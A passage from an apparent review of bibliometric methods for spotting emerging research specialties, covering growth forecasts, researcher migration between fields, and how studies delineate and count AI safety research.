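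| Uncertainty | conflicting predictions | hardly studied |

Bibliometric studies measure growth more than any other attribute of emergence, but they can't see it at the start because the papers don't exist yet. Early signs of coherence, such as conference sessions, come closest to showing a group forming, but they can mislead. Rotolo and colleagues point out that people seeking government money for nanotechnology had a reason to present it as one field, when others might have seen a label for miscellaneous materials research.

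### New, growing or renamed

Glänzel (2012), in *Bibliometric methods for detecting and analysing emerging research topics*, treats three kinds of cluster as signs of emergence: an existing cluster with exceptional growth, a completely new cluster with roots in older ones, and an existing cluster whose subject has shifted strongly. Of these, only a completely new cluster is likely to be a newly formed group. A cluster that looks new may also be an older one under a new name, which comparing citations with vocabulary helps to detect.

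| Case | Cited papers shared with an earlier cluster | Vocabulary | Papers per year, under all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| New group | few | new | rising from almost nothing |
| Old group, growing | many | mostly the same | rising from an established level |
| Old group, renamed | many | new | roughly level |

Real cases are harder to classify, because an old group can take a new name and grow at the same time, and a new group may keep citing the classics of its parent field. Knowing which fields the authors came from helps in these cases.

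A cluster can also look new because the algorithm divided the papers differently. Glänzel compared public health research from 1999–2003 with research from 2004–2008 and found a completely new cluster of 5,945 papers, a fifth of the discipline, which Glänzel called "environmental factors". Its keywords concerned malaria and infections, while its most strongly connected papers dealt with heat waves and air pollution. A cluster this mixed probably contains several specialties, and some of them may be old.

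### Matching clusters by shared papers

Small (2005), in *Tracking and Predicting Growth Areas in Science*, tracked co-citation clusters across three overlapping six-year periods, the last two being 1997–2002 and 1998–2003. Clusters in consecutive periods match if they share enough highly cited papers, measured by cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.1. For example, a cluster of 20 papers and a later one of 30 match if they share five, because the cosine is 5/√(20 × 30) = 0.20, but not if they share only two, which gives 0.08. Small called a chain of matched clusters a string. Strings can branch and merge, but 83% of the 3,651 he found were simple lines.

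In the last period, 37% of clusters contained no papers from the period before. The largest of these was about SARS, plainly a new area of research, and had 25 highly cited papers, all but two from 2003. But about 20 of the 90 largest new clusters came at least partly from special issues of journals, in which the authors had cited each other's papers.

A 37% share is high for two six-year periods that overlap by five years. Clusters averaged only four highly cited papers, so much of the apparent novelty probably comes from papers crossing the citation cut-off.

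### Small's currency measure

Small then tested whether clusters of recent papers grow faster. For a period of s years, he defined currency as

100 × [(s − 1) − (last year − mean year)]/(s − 1)

where the mean year is the average publication year of the cluster's highly cited papers. A cluster from 1998–2003 with a mean year of 2002 has a currency of 100 × (5 − 1)/5 = 80%. If all its papers are from 2003, currency is 100%, and if all are from 1998, it is 0%.

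Small compared currency with growth in 5,477 transitions from one period to the next. Strings with a currency above 80% grew by 35% on average, while those at 20% or below shrank by 11%. But individual strings varied widely. The correlation was only 0.20, so currency accounted for about 4% of the variation in growth. Of the strings that lost more than half their papers, 8% had a currency above 80%.

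Currency predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.43, but Small expected this because citations usually peak two or three years after publication. The test also left out clusters with no successor, since a string needs at least two clusters. Recent clusters that disappeared immediately therefore didn't count against the measure.

### Bursts

Jon Kleinberg's *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (2002) proposed a method for finding sudden rises in the use of a term. The method treats the stream of papers that use the term as moving between levels of activity, each with a higher expected rate than the one below. It finds the sequence of levels that best fits the gaps between papers, with a penalty for each move up. Without the penalty, every short gap would count as a burst.

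Suppose 101 papers use a term, 30 days apart on average, and the next level has twice the normal rate. With a common setting, the penalty for moving up to that level is the natural logarithm of the number of gaps, ln 100 = 4.6. A gap of six days fits the higher level better by ln 2 − 6/30 = 0.49. Nine such gaps in a row add up to 4.4, which is less than the penalty, but ten add up to 4.9, so the program reports a burst.

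The burst's start date is the date of the paper before the first short gap, as Binder explains in *kleinberg {bursts}*, the documentation for a program that uses the method. Someone following the papers as they appeared would not have seen the tenth short gap until about 60 days after that date. The method therefore dates a rise earlier than anyone could have detected it.

A burst describes a rise in a term's use that has already begun, so it has no hit rate as a forecast. The terms that burst also may not name research areas. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* reports 89 bursts in 7,414 publications with the keyword "artificial intelligence" and 161 in 1,075 grants from the US National Science Foundation. The eight terms on both lists included "deep learning" and "expert systems", but also "component" and "control".

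### Forecasting which clusters will grow

In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) made forecasts for about 100,000 direct-citation clusters covering all of science. They define exceptional growth as a rise of more than 8% a year in a cluster's share of all papers, measured from its peak to three years after the forecast. Measuring from the peak keeps a recovery from counting as growth. Suppose a cluster's share is 10 papers per million at its peak in 2012, 9 when the forecast is made in 2014, and 12 in 2017. Its share grew 10% a year from 2014 but only 3.7% a year from its peak, so it doesn't qualify.

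The forecast combines four measures: how recently the cluster peaked, how young its papers are, whether its references have become more recent, and how many of its papers are in 250 leading journals. The age of the papers has the most weight.

Klavans and colleagues judged the forecasts by the critical success index, which weather forecasters use for rare events. It is the number of correct alarms divided by the total of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Their target was 25%, about the level of storm forecasts three days ahead, which are right one time in three and predict half of all storms. The next table gives some results for 2014 to 2017, for clusters with at least 20 papers in 2014. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and recall is the share of fast-growing clusters that the forecast identified.

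| Field | Clusters | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Civics (politics, law, economics) | 4,473 | 155 | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields met the target. In computing, where 5% of clusters grew exceptionally, an alarm was about eight times as likely to be right as a random pick.

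These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Klavans and colleagues chose the weights using outcomes from 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 forecasts in the table were not a test on new data. With only four weights to set and 161,660 cases, this probably made little difference. They also set the number of alarms at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later grew, a number no forecaster could know in advance.

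A bigger limitation for finding new specialties is that the clusters were built from papers up to 2012, and later papers were assigned to those same clusters. A specialty that formed in 2013 therefore could not have its own cluster. The minimum of 20 papers also excludes many young specialties, but it is justified because a cluster with five papers would need only two more in three years to count as exceptional.

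*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same method to 126,915 clusters from a larger, merged database. It tested the method on three past periods between 2014 and 2019, with nine runs of the clustering algorithm for each. The average critical success index was 0.17, or 17 correct alarms for every 83 false alarms and misses combined.

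For AI clusters, the index averaged 0.19 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because different runs produced different AI clusters. If a forecast flags as many clusters as actually grow exceptionally, an index of 0.19 means that about a third of the flagged clusters do so. Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast that 161 of 600 AI clusters would grow exceptionally between May 2020 and May 2023, including clusters on interpretable machine learning and on bias and fairness.

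### Sudden growth in AI research

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They argue that major topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew steadily from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

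They then looked for an early-warning signature. A topic has it if it meets four criteria:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics in 2022. A topic "exploded" if its yearly count reached at least three times the 2022 level by 2025.

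| | Exploded | Did not explode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the 71 topics that matched the signature, 19 exploded, giving a precision of 27% and a recall of 63%. Since 13.5% of all the topics exploded, 71 random picks would have found about ten. One of the misses was interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold but was too old to meet the first criterion.

In the 2025 data, 126 topics had the signature. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest watching reasoning, AI agents, multimodal language models, retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model looks up documents before answering) and world models from 2026 to 2028. They expect reasoning to reach perhaps 500 papers a year, up from 216. They also expect mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, to grow from 100 papers in 2025 to perhaps 300–500 a year by 2027.

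A topic that grows steadily by about 44% a year also triples in three years, so the test provides little evidence about whether topics grow in sudden jumps. The definition of an explosion also depends on the growth of the whole field, although Khanbayov and Kurban say it doesn't. The five conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple its count while increasing its share by only about a third.

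Khanbayov and Kurban's test was also not fully out of sample, because the criteria came from five past successes. One of these was 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing scenes, which emerged in their data only in 2024. They also didn't compare the signature with a simple rule, such as picking the fastest-growing topics, or check whether the authors who use a keyword form a group.

### Rare events and false alarms

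Suppose a map of science has 100,000 clusters, of which 1,000 will take off. A detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Will take off | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 4,950 | 5,650 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 94,050 | 94,350 |

Only 12% of the alarms are correct, because clusters that won't take off outnumber those that will by 99 to 1. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.7% of the clusters that won't take off. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this problem, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct about 99% of the clusters.

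An alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of a take-off from 1% to 12%. That may be enough if experts can read through 5,650 clusters, but not if a funder wants to act on each alarm.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all candidates that take off. If 13.5% of candidates took off, as in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, 69% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Their own signature wrongly flagged 27% of the topics that didn't explode, and if it had the same error rates on the map of 100,000 clusters, only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

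### How to build a fair backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data and checks the forecasts against what happened next. A backtest that includes only successful topics can't measure the method's false-alarm rate. Rotolo and colleagues complain that researchers seldom compare emerging technologies with ones that could have emerged but didn't. If every successful topic had appeared at three conferences early on, doing so would look like a perfect predictor of success, even if failed topics had done the same.

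A fair backtest should meet several conditions:

1. Use the database as it was on the forecast date. Databases keep adding old papers. Klavans and colleagues' first set had 2.17 million papers from 2012, and later updates added another 247,000 from that year.
2. Build the clusters and keyword lists from those data alone, because later citations can reveal which papers will turn out to belong together.
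3. Define success and fix the weights and the number of alarms before looking at the outcomes.
4. Measure growth as a share of all papers, so that growth of the database doesn't look like growth of the field. Even shares can mislead if the database adds many journals from one field.
5. Score every candidate, including those that shrink or disappear, and report the base rate.
6. Repeat the test for several dates and several runs of the clustering algorithm.
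7. Compare the method with a simple rule.

In Klavans and colleagues' data, 18% of the clusters that had at least 20 papers and were at their peak share in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally. Those that did accounted for 967 of the 1,177 exceptionally growing clusters of that size. A simple rule that flagged every cluster of that size at its peak would therefore have scored a critical success index of 0.17, the same as Rahkovsky and colleagues' average on different data.

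For the second condition, Klavans and colleagues suggest building the clusters from data up to a given year, then adding one year of data at a time and rerunning the Leiden algorithm starting from the previous clusters. Each year's forecast would then use only the papers and citations available by that year.

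## Tracing researchers who move between fields

A new specialty gets many of its first members from older fields, so researchers' publication histories can help show whether a growing topic has formed a new group. Migration means a lasting shift of most of a researcher's work from one field to another. In publication data, it is easy to confuse with a side project, a change in the whole field, or a new name for old work.

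| Case | What the record shows | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting move | most of the author's papers are in a new field | whether later papers stay there |
| Side project | a few papers are in a new field | whether most work continues in the old one |
| Field drift | the author's subject changes | whether colleagues from the same field changed in the same way |
| New label | the author's keywords or journals change | whether the papers still cite the same earlier work |

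For example, the change of methods in machine translation could make someone who never left that field seem to have migrated into statistics.

### Measuring a move

The analyst first collects each author's papers, then sorts them into fields and works out the share in each field for an early and a later period. A common measure of distance is 1 minus the cosine of the two sets of shares:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

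Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the early and later shares in field i. The distance is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if the two periods have no field in common.

Suppose 80% of a researcher's early papers are on reinforcement learning (training systems through rewards), 20% are on neuroscience and none are on AI safety. The later shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. Multiplying each early share by the later share for the same field and adding the results gives 0.08 + 0.02 + 0 = 0.10. Dividing this by √0.68 × √0.66 = 0.67 gives a cosine of 0.15. The distance is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, a large move.

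A coarser classification might group reinforcement learning and AI safety under "artificial intelligence". The researcher's shares would then go from 80% AI and 20% neuroscience to 90% and 10%. The distance would drop to 0.01, too small to detect the move.

Broad subject categories can hide changes in what researchers study. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP). OpenAlex, an open database of publications, placed about 74% of the papers in a single subfield, "Artificial Intelligence". Jurgens compared researchers who had shifted at least 10 percentage points of their papers away from NLP venues with those whose share had changed by no more than 5 points. Measured by OpenAlex subfields, both groups had a median cosine similarity of about 0.95 between their earlier and later work. When Jurgens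 sorted the papers into 50 clusters using embeddings, the researchers who had moved away from NLP venues had clearly changed topics more.

Where people publish is also a poor guide to what they work on. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the share of these researchers' papers at general machine learning venues rose by 8.6 percentage points on average. Jurgens split the group's overall shift into a part due to authors changing topics and a part due to papers on the same topic going to different venues. With OpenAlex subfields as the topics, the change of venue accounted for 58% of the shift, though that figure may include some topic changes within subfields. Classifying researchers by venue would therefore count many people who kept their subject as migrants.

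Small samples can also produce a large distance by chance. If an author has two papers in each period, and each paper is equally likely to be in either of two fields, there is a 1 in 8 chance that both early papers are in one field and both later papers in the other. An analyst can shuffle the order of each author's papers to see how much distance chance alone produces.

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) applied a similar null model to authors who publish in more than one subfield. It covered 2,195 researchers who had published on agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, in ecology, epidemiology or oncology. Of the oncology authors, 28% had also published in one of the other two subfields, compared with at least 96% expected if articles were assigned to subfields at random. The observed share rose to 66% when the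 analysis included the rest of biology, so the measured amount of movement depends heavily on which fields are in the data.

### Errors in author records

Software that matches papers to authors makes mistakes that particularly affect movers. It can create a false mover by merging two people with the same name, such as a physicist and a younger biologist, or hide a real one by splitting one person's papers into two records. Suppose 20 of 1,000 authors really move, and the software hides five of them and creates ten false movers. The analyst then sees 25 movers, and 40% of them are false.

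A leading algorithm, by Caron and van Eck, gives points for features that two author records share. According to *Ranking mobility and impact inequality in early academic careers* (2023), these include affiliations, co-authors, journals, subject categories and references. Someone who changes field may change all of these at once, so the algorithm is most likely to mistake one person for several authors when that person has moved furthest. *The many faces of mobility* (2018), which used the same algorithm to study scientists' changes of affiliation, warned that its results probably underestimate mobility for this reason.

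Checking a sample of authorship records by hand helps reveal errors in author identification. *The demography of the peripatetic researcher* (2019) tested its results on international moves against 7,000 hand-checked authorship records. The main results held, but the study still called author identification an important challenge to the validity of the data. For moves between fields, the sample should include many apparent movers, because an error among them matters more than an error among other researchers.

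### How far and how often researchers move

Most physicists stay close to their early subjects. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, studied 14,715 physicists who had at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. They used the journals' subject codes to sort papers into 67 topics, then measured the distance between the topics of each physicist's first eight and last eight papers. The number of physicists fell roughly exponentially as the distance increased, so small changes were common and complete changes very rare.

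When Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, large changes of subject became much rarer, which suggests that many of the real changes were not due to chance. When they replaced each subject with a random one, most physicists seemed to have made large changes, whereas in reality people usually move to related subjects. The data cover only one society's physics journals. A physicist who left for neuroscience and never published in those journals again would seem to have stopped doing research, so the study can't show how often physicists leave physics.

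How far researchers move between topics is separate from how often they switch. Suppose two authors each write three papers on topic A and three on topic B, one in the order AAABBB and the other in the order ABABAB. The first author switches once and ends up in a completely different topic, so the distance between the first three papers and the last three is 1. The second switches after every paper, but the distance is only 0.2. The first author seems to have migrated to a new topic, while the second seems to be running two projects side by side. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) therefore measures both how often and how far researchers switch.

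In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) measured how often physicists change topics. They took 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in a single society's journals and linked each person's papers when they shared a reference. They then used an algorithm that maximizes modularity to divide each person's papers into topics, typically about four. Physicists who started more recently had about as many topics as earlier ones but switched between them more often. The most productive 10% switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more after that. Those with the most citations per paper switched less throughout their careers.

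These topics come from one person's papers at a time, so all four may belong to the same specialty. The rise in switching is therefore weak evidence that more people are moving between specialties.

Collaborators may draw people into a new topic. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, studied 20 topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine. Among researchers who had never published on a topic, those with one coauthor who had were much more likely to publish on it in the following years than those with none. The likelihood kept rising with the number of such coauthors.

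If each contact independently gave a 5% chance of switching, two contacts would give a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²). In most of the 20 topics, the chance rose faster than it would if contacts acted independently, though it rose more slowly in fluid dynamics and statistical physics. Venturini and colleagues acknowledge that people with many contacts in a topic may already have been interested in it. They also count a single paper as a switch, so their results include side projects as well as lasting moves.

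### The pivot penalty

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hill and colleagues measured how far papers depart from their authors' earlier work by comparing the mix of journals cited in each. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have, a pattern Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty.

Researchers who move may differ from those who stay. For example, someone whose research is going badly may be more likely to try a new subject, which would produce a penalty even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of a subject or pulled them into one, and found a penalty there too. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since researchers could still choose how to respond.

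In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data and broad scope of an earlier version of the paper but questioned its use of journals instead of fields. Jurgens's results support this concern, because the NLP researchers changed venues more than topics. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty.

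*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even in PhD admissions, before applicants have a reputation or network to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to reduce the penalty by about three quarters. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate than others and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. A young specialty may therefore attract many outsiders but keep few of them.

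### What newcomers reveal about a young specialty

Data on newcomers to a specialty can show how many come from outside, which fields they come from, whether they stay and whether they bring methods with them. The first figure depends on whether people starting their careers count as newcomers. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which tracks computer scientists between AI, systems and theory, counts them along with people who move in from another area. If 10 researchers from other areas and 40 new students join a specialty, this method gives an inflow of 50, though only 10 have moved.

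*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for computer science as a whole. About 308,600 people posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025, and 66% of them had posted their first since 2021. When Li and colleagues linked arXiv authors to their publications elsewhere, they found that about three quarters of those who first posted between 2010 and 2024 had published before. The largest group had already published in computer science. Of those who had published only in other fields, nearly three quarters came from engineering or from the life sciences and medicine.

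Li and colleagues also measured how many people publishing in computer science for the first time published in the field again within three years. Those whose first paper had an established computer scientist as co-author were 1.37 times as likely to do so as those on teams made up only of newcomers. The difference was 19.2 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 71% and 52%. This gap may arise because established researchers choose more committed newcomers. Many people in both groups did not publish in the field again within three years, so a single paper is weak evidence of a move.

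*Advancement of Circular Economy Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examined a younger field, research on the circular economy, which aims to keep materials in use. It found that many of the field's researchers had worked in other disciplines before 2015. The field's faster-growing areas had taken in more newcomers, which is unsurprising because more papers usually need more authors.

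To find out whether newcomers bring methods with them, an analyst can check whether their first papers in the specialty cite methods from their old field that existing members had hardly ever cited. If existing members then start citing them too, the methods have probably spread.

### Who has moved into AI safety?

There seems to be no published bibliometric study of how many people have moved into AI safety from physics, mathematics, neuroscience or philosophy. The closest evidence comes from fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months.

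PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. Of its 20 fellows in 2022, about five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. PIBBSS set out to recruit from such fields, so we can't infer from these numbers where AI safety researchers in general come from. The organisers believed the programme had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, but said it was largely too early to tell whether people would stay.

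In its account of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS describes a mathematician who derived new results in a theory of how neural networks learn, and a biomedical researcher who studied how often features inside a language model occur together. Both plausibly brought skills from their earlier fields, but PIBBSS doesn't report how often this happens.

Other fellowship data have the same gaps. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, leaves retention and the role of academic background for later work. A 2025 survey of alumni of MATS, a large AI safety fellowship, received 123 responses about employers, funding and publications, but doesn't report which fields people came from. Replying was optional, so the results probably overrepresent engaged and successful alumni.

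A proper study would need:

1. lists of AI safety authors under several definitions of the field, including authors of forum posts and company reports
2. each author's full publication history in all fields, with a sample checked by hand
3. a classification fine enough to separate AI safety from the rest of machine learning
4. degree subjects, since someone who trained in physics but published nothing there has no earlier papers to classify
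5. several years of later work, to separate lasting moves from side projects
6. a comparison group of similar researchers who stayed in their original fields.

Including forum posts would make a large difference. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 68% of the alumni surveyed had published alignment research during or since the programme, and the most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong (45%). A study of journals and conferences alone would miss people who publish only on LessWrong.

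Even the full dataset would omit people whose companies don't publish their work, and an analyst could mistake them for people who have left research. Of the roughly 155,600 people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025. Some had probably stopped doing research, but others may have published elsewhere or taken jobs where their work stays private.

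## How much AI safety research there is, and where citation maps place it

Counting the people who have moved into AI safety requires first deciding which papers belong to the field. This step, called delineation, is unusually hard for AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories. Counts of AI safety papers therefore range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

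### Six corpora

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh screened papers individually and kept 383 (*AI Safety for Everyone*, 2025), a set they later extended to 1,780 (*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, 2026). Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched Scopus, a large commercial index, for two phrases (*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, 2025). *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, used a language model to find AI safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Toner and Acharya counted the papers in eight clusters of a citation map (*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, 2022). The largest figure comes from a trained classifier (ETO, *Still a drop in the bucket*).

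| Corpus | Papers | Period | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 | to 1 November 2023 | database search and reference lists, then screening by hand |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 | 1995 to June 2025 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in title, abstract or keywords |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 1,780 | to 9 July 2025 | the 383, plus 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers |
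| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2,328 | 2019 to 2026 | a language model's reading of titles and abstracts |
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 | map as it stood before August 2021 | every paper in eight clusters |
| ETO | about 45,000 | 2018 to 2023 | classifier based on a broad definition |

The largest corpus is about 117 times the size of the smallest. The difference comes mostly from the rules for selecting papers. The periods they cover explain little of it, because both end in late 2023 and the largest excludes everything before 2018. Screening by hand limits a corpus to what a small team can read, and a phrase search finds only papers that use the phrase, while counting whole clusters includes every paper in them, relevant or not.

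The definitions also differ, especially at the border with AI ethics. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, treat AI ethics as a branch of AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which analyses 69,290 papers, limits AI safety to work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems. It puts reliability and explainability in a separate category because researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics count them as part of their field.

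| Kind of work | ETO | Toner and Acharya | *Whose Safety?* | Juric and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General robustness | safety | safety | separate class | safety |
| Explaining a model's decisions | safety | safety | separate class | safety |
| Reducing bias in AI systems | safety | not searched for | ethics | safety |
| Protecting privacy | mostly left out | not searched for | ethics | safety |
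| Arguments about what fairness means | left out | not searched for | ethics | safety, as AI ethics |

### Searching for words

Juric and colleagues made the earliest of these counts, in January 2020. They wrote 13 queries on topics such as fairness, value alignment and reward hacking (when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted). They adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample of results was on topic, then ran them on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They found strong growth since 2015, driven mainly by interpretability and explainable AI.

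The most common keywords in Juric and colleagues' results included forecasting (1,289 papers), decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). Fuzzy systems reason with degrees of truth, and engineers were using them long before anyone spoke of AI safety. Juric and colleagues suggest that researchers had begun to propose them as a complement to deep learning.

The wording of the queries offers a simpler explanation. One query matched records containing "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability" anywhere in the record, and people who build fuzzy systems or decision trees often advertise them as interpretable. A paper that forecasts electricity demand with readable rules is about interpretability, so it would pass a purity check, but it counts as AI safety only if all interpretability research does.

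A purity of 90% also does not measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. For example, the value alignment query required the word "ethics", so it would have missed technical papers without that word.

Azmi and colleagues' search for "AI safety" or "safe AI", by contrast, finds little unrelated work but misses research on the same problems under other names. It matched two documents from 2016, 198 from 2024, and 120 from 2025 up to 20 June. Some of this growth may come from researchers adopting a newly popular label for work they were already doing.

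The phrase search also ranks institutions oddly. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford for first place with 25 documents, and Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville researcher, is an author of 25 documents. Carnegie Mellon University has 17, compared with 646 in ETO's newest data. Azmi and colleagues also report that technical and governance papers form separate groups, with less than 10% of references crossing between them. This figure is hard to assess because their methods section describes no network that links papers by citation. If correct, it would be useful evidence that AI safety is not a single specialty.

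Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined a word search with human judgement for their 2025 review. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers with an AI term, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about the design, training, use or removal of a system. The last condition can't have excluded much, because "model" and "data" both met it. The search returned 2,666 papers, which seems low for such broad terms. Following references from 11 influential papers added 117 more. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 papers, or 14% of the total.

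The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train classifiers that still work when some training labels are wrong. A map of co-occurring terms had four clusters: concerns about people and society, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, and that the common view that it focuses on existential risk is too narrow.

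The papers show that a broad technical literature exists, but the review's method biases it toward this conclusion. Searching for "robust" brings in papers on statistical robustness, and the focus on peer-reviewed work leaves out much of the writing on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review omits LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for some communities.

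### A classifier's count

ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems work as intended in the real world with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, bias, testing and alignment with human values. The definition ordinarily excludes research agendas, so it might not cover "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set out technical problems for AI researchers.

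ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus of over 280 million articles describes how ETO built the classifier. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, text patterns or dates, used them to roughly label a larger set of articles, and trained the final classifier on those rough labels.

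On articles held back for testing, the classifier's precision was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%. If these rates applied to all 45,000 articles on the list, about 32,900 would be correct and the classifier would have missed another 8,300, making the true total about 41,200. The count of 45,000 could therefore be roughly right even though more than a quarter of the articles on the list didn't belong.

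But the test rates may not apply to the whole corpus. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were on AI safety and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. At that error rate, it would flag more than 13% of all AI research, but it flags only about 2%, so most AI papers must be easier to reject than those in the test. The precision of the full list could be higher or lower than 73%.

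The most often quoted figures are now out of date. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%. The next edition counted 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. AI safety stayed at about 2% of AI research in both editions because AI research as a whole was also growing quickly.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a 2026 update that covers 2019 to 2024. ETO now lists 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one author at a US organisation, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. China has 6,772, or 12%. The number of articles from China grew by 365% over the period, compared with 66% for the United States.

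Changes in the data must account for some of the fall in the US share of articles, from 40% in the first edition to 30% in the second and 21% in the third. The second edition's figures imply about 13,500 US articles, more than the third edition's 11,829. The third edition's period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so a real fall would require fewer US articles in 2024 than in 2018, which is implausible because US output rose by two thirds from 2019 to 2024. ETO mentions more accurate records of authors' affiliations, which may explain much of the drop.

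The conference count, which uses a definition close to the one in *Whose Safety?*, shows AI safety rising from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences, which had not yet taken place. This 25-fold rise and ETO's steady 2% could both be accurate, because ETO measures broadly defined safety research as a share of all AI research, including a great deal of applied work in medicine and other areas, while the conference count measures narrowly defined safety research as a share of papers at a few selective venues.

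The forum post also checked how many safety papers had a connection to any of a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. The share fell from five out of nine in 2019 to 150 out of 954 (16%) in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that most of the growth comes from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. The check depends on a hand-picked list and misses some connections, but an error large enough to reverse the trend seems unlikely.

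### Eight clusters on a citation map

Toner and Acharya wanted to see where AI safety fell within the wider literature. They used an early version of CSET's Map of Science, which grouped papers by citation links alone. They limited AI safety to technical research on unintended AI behaviour and, drawing on three overviews of the field, chose three categories to look for:

- Robustness: keeping a system reliable when someone attacks it or conditions change.
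- Interpretability: making it possible for people to understand how a model works.
- Reward learning: having a system learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal.

They then searched the map in four steps:

1. They listed keywords for each category, such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" (the asterisk allows any ending) and "imitation learning", plus general terms such as "AI alignment" and "superintelligence". They left out "distributional shift" because many areas of machine learning use it.
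2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
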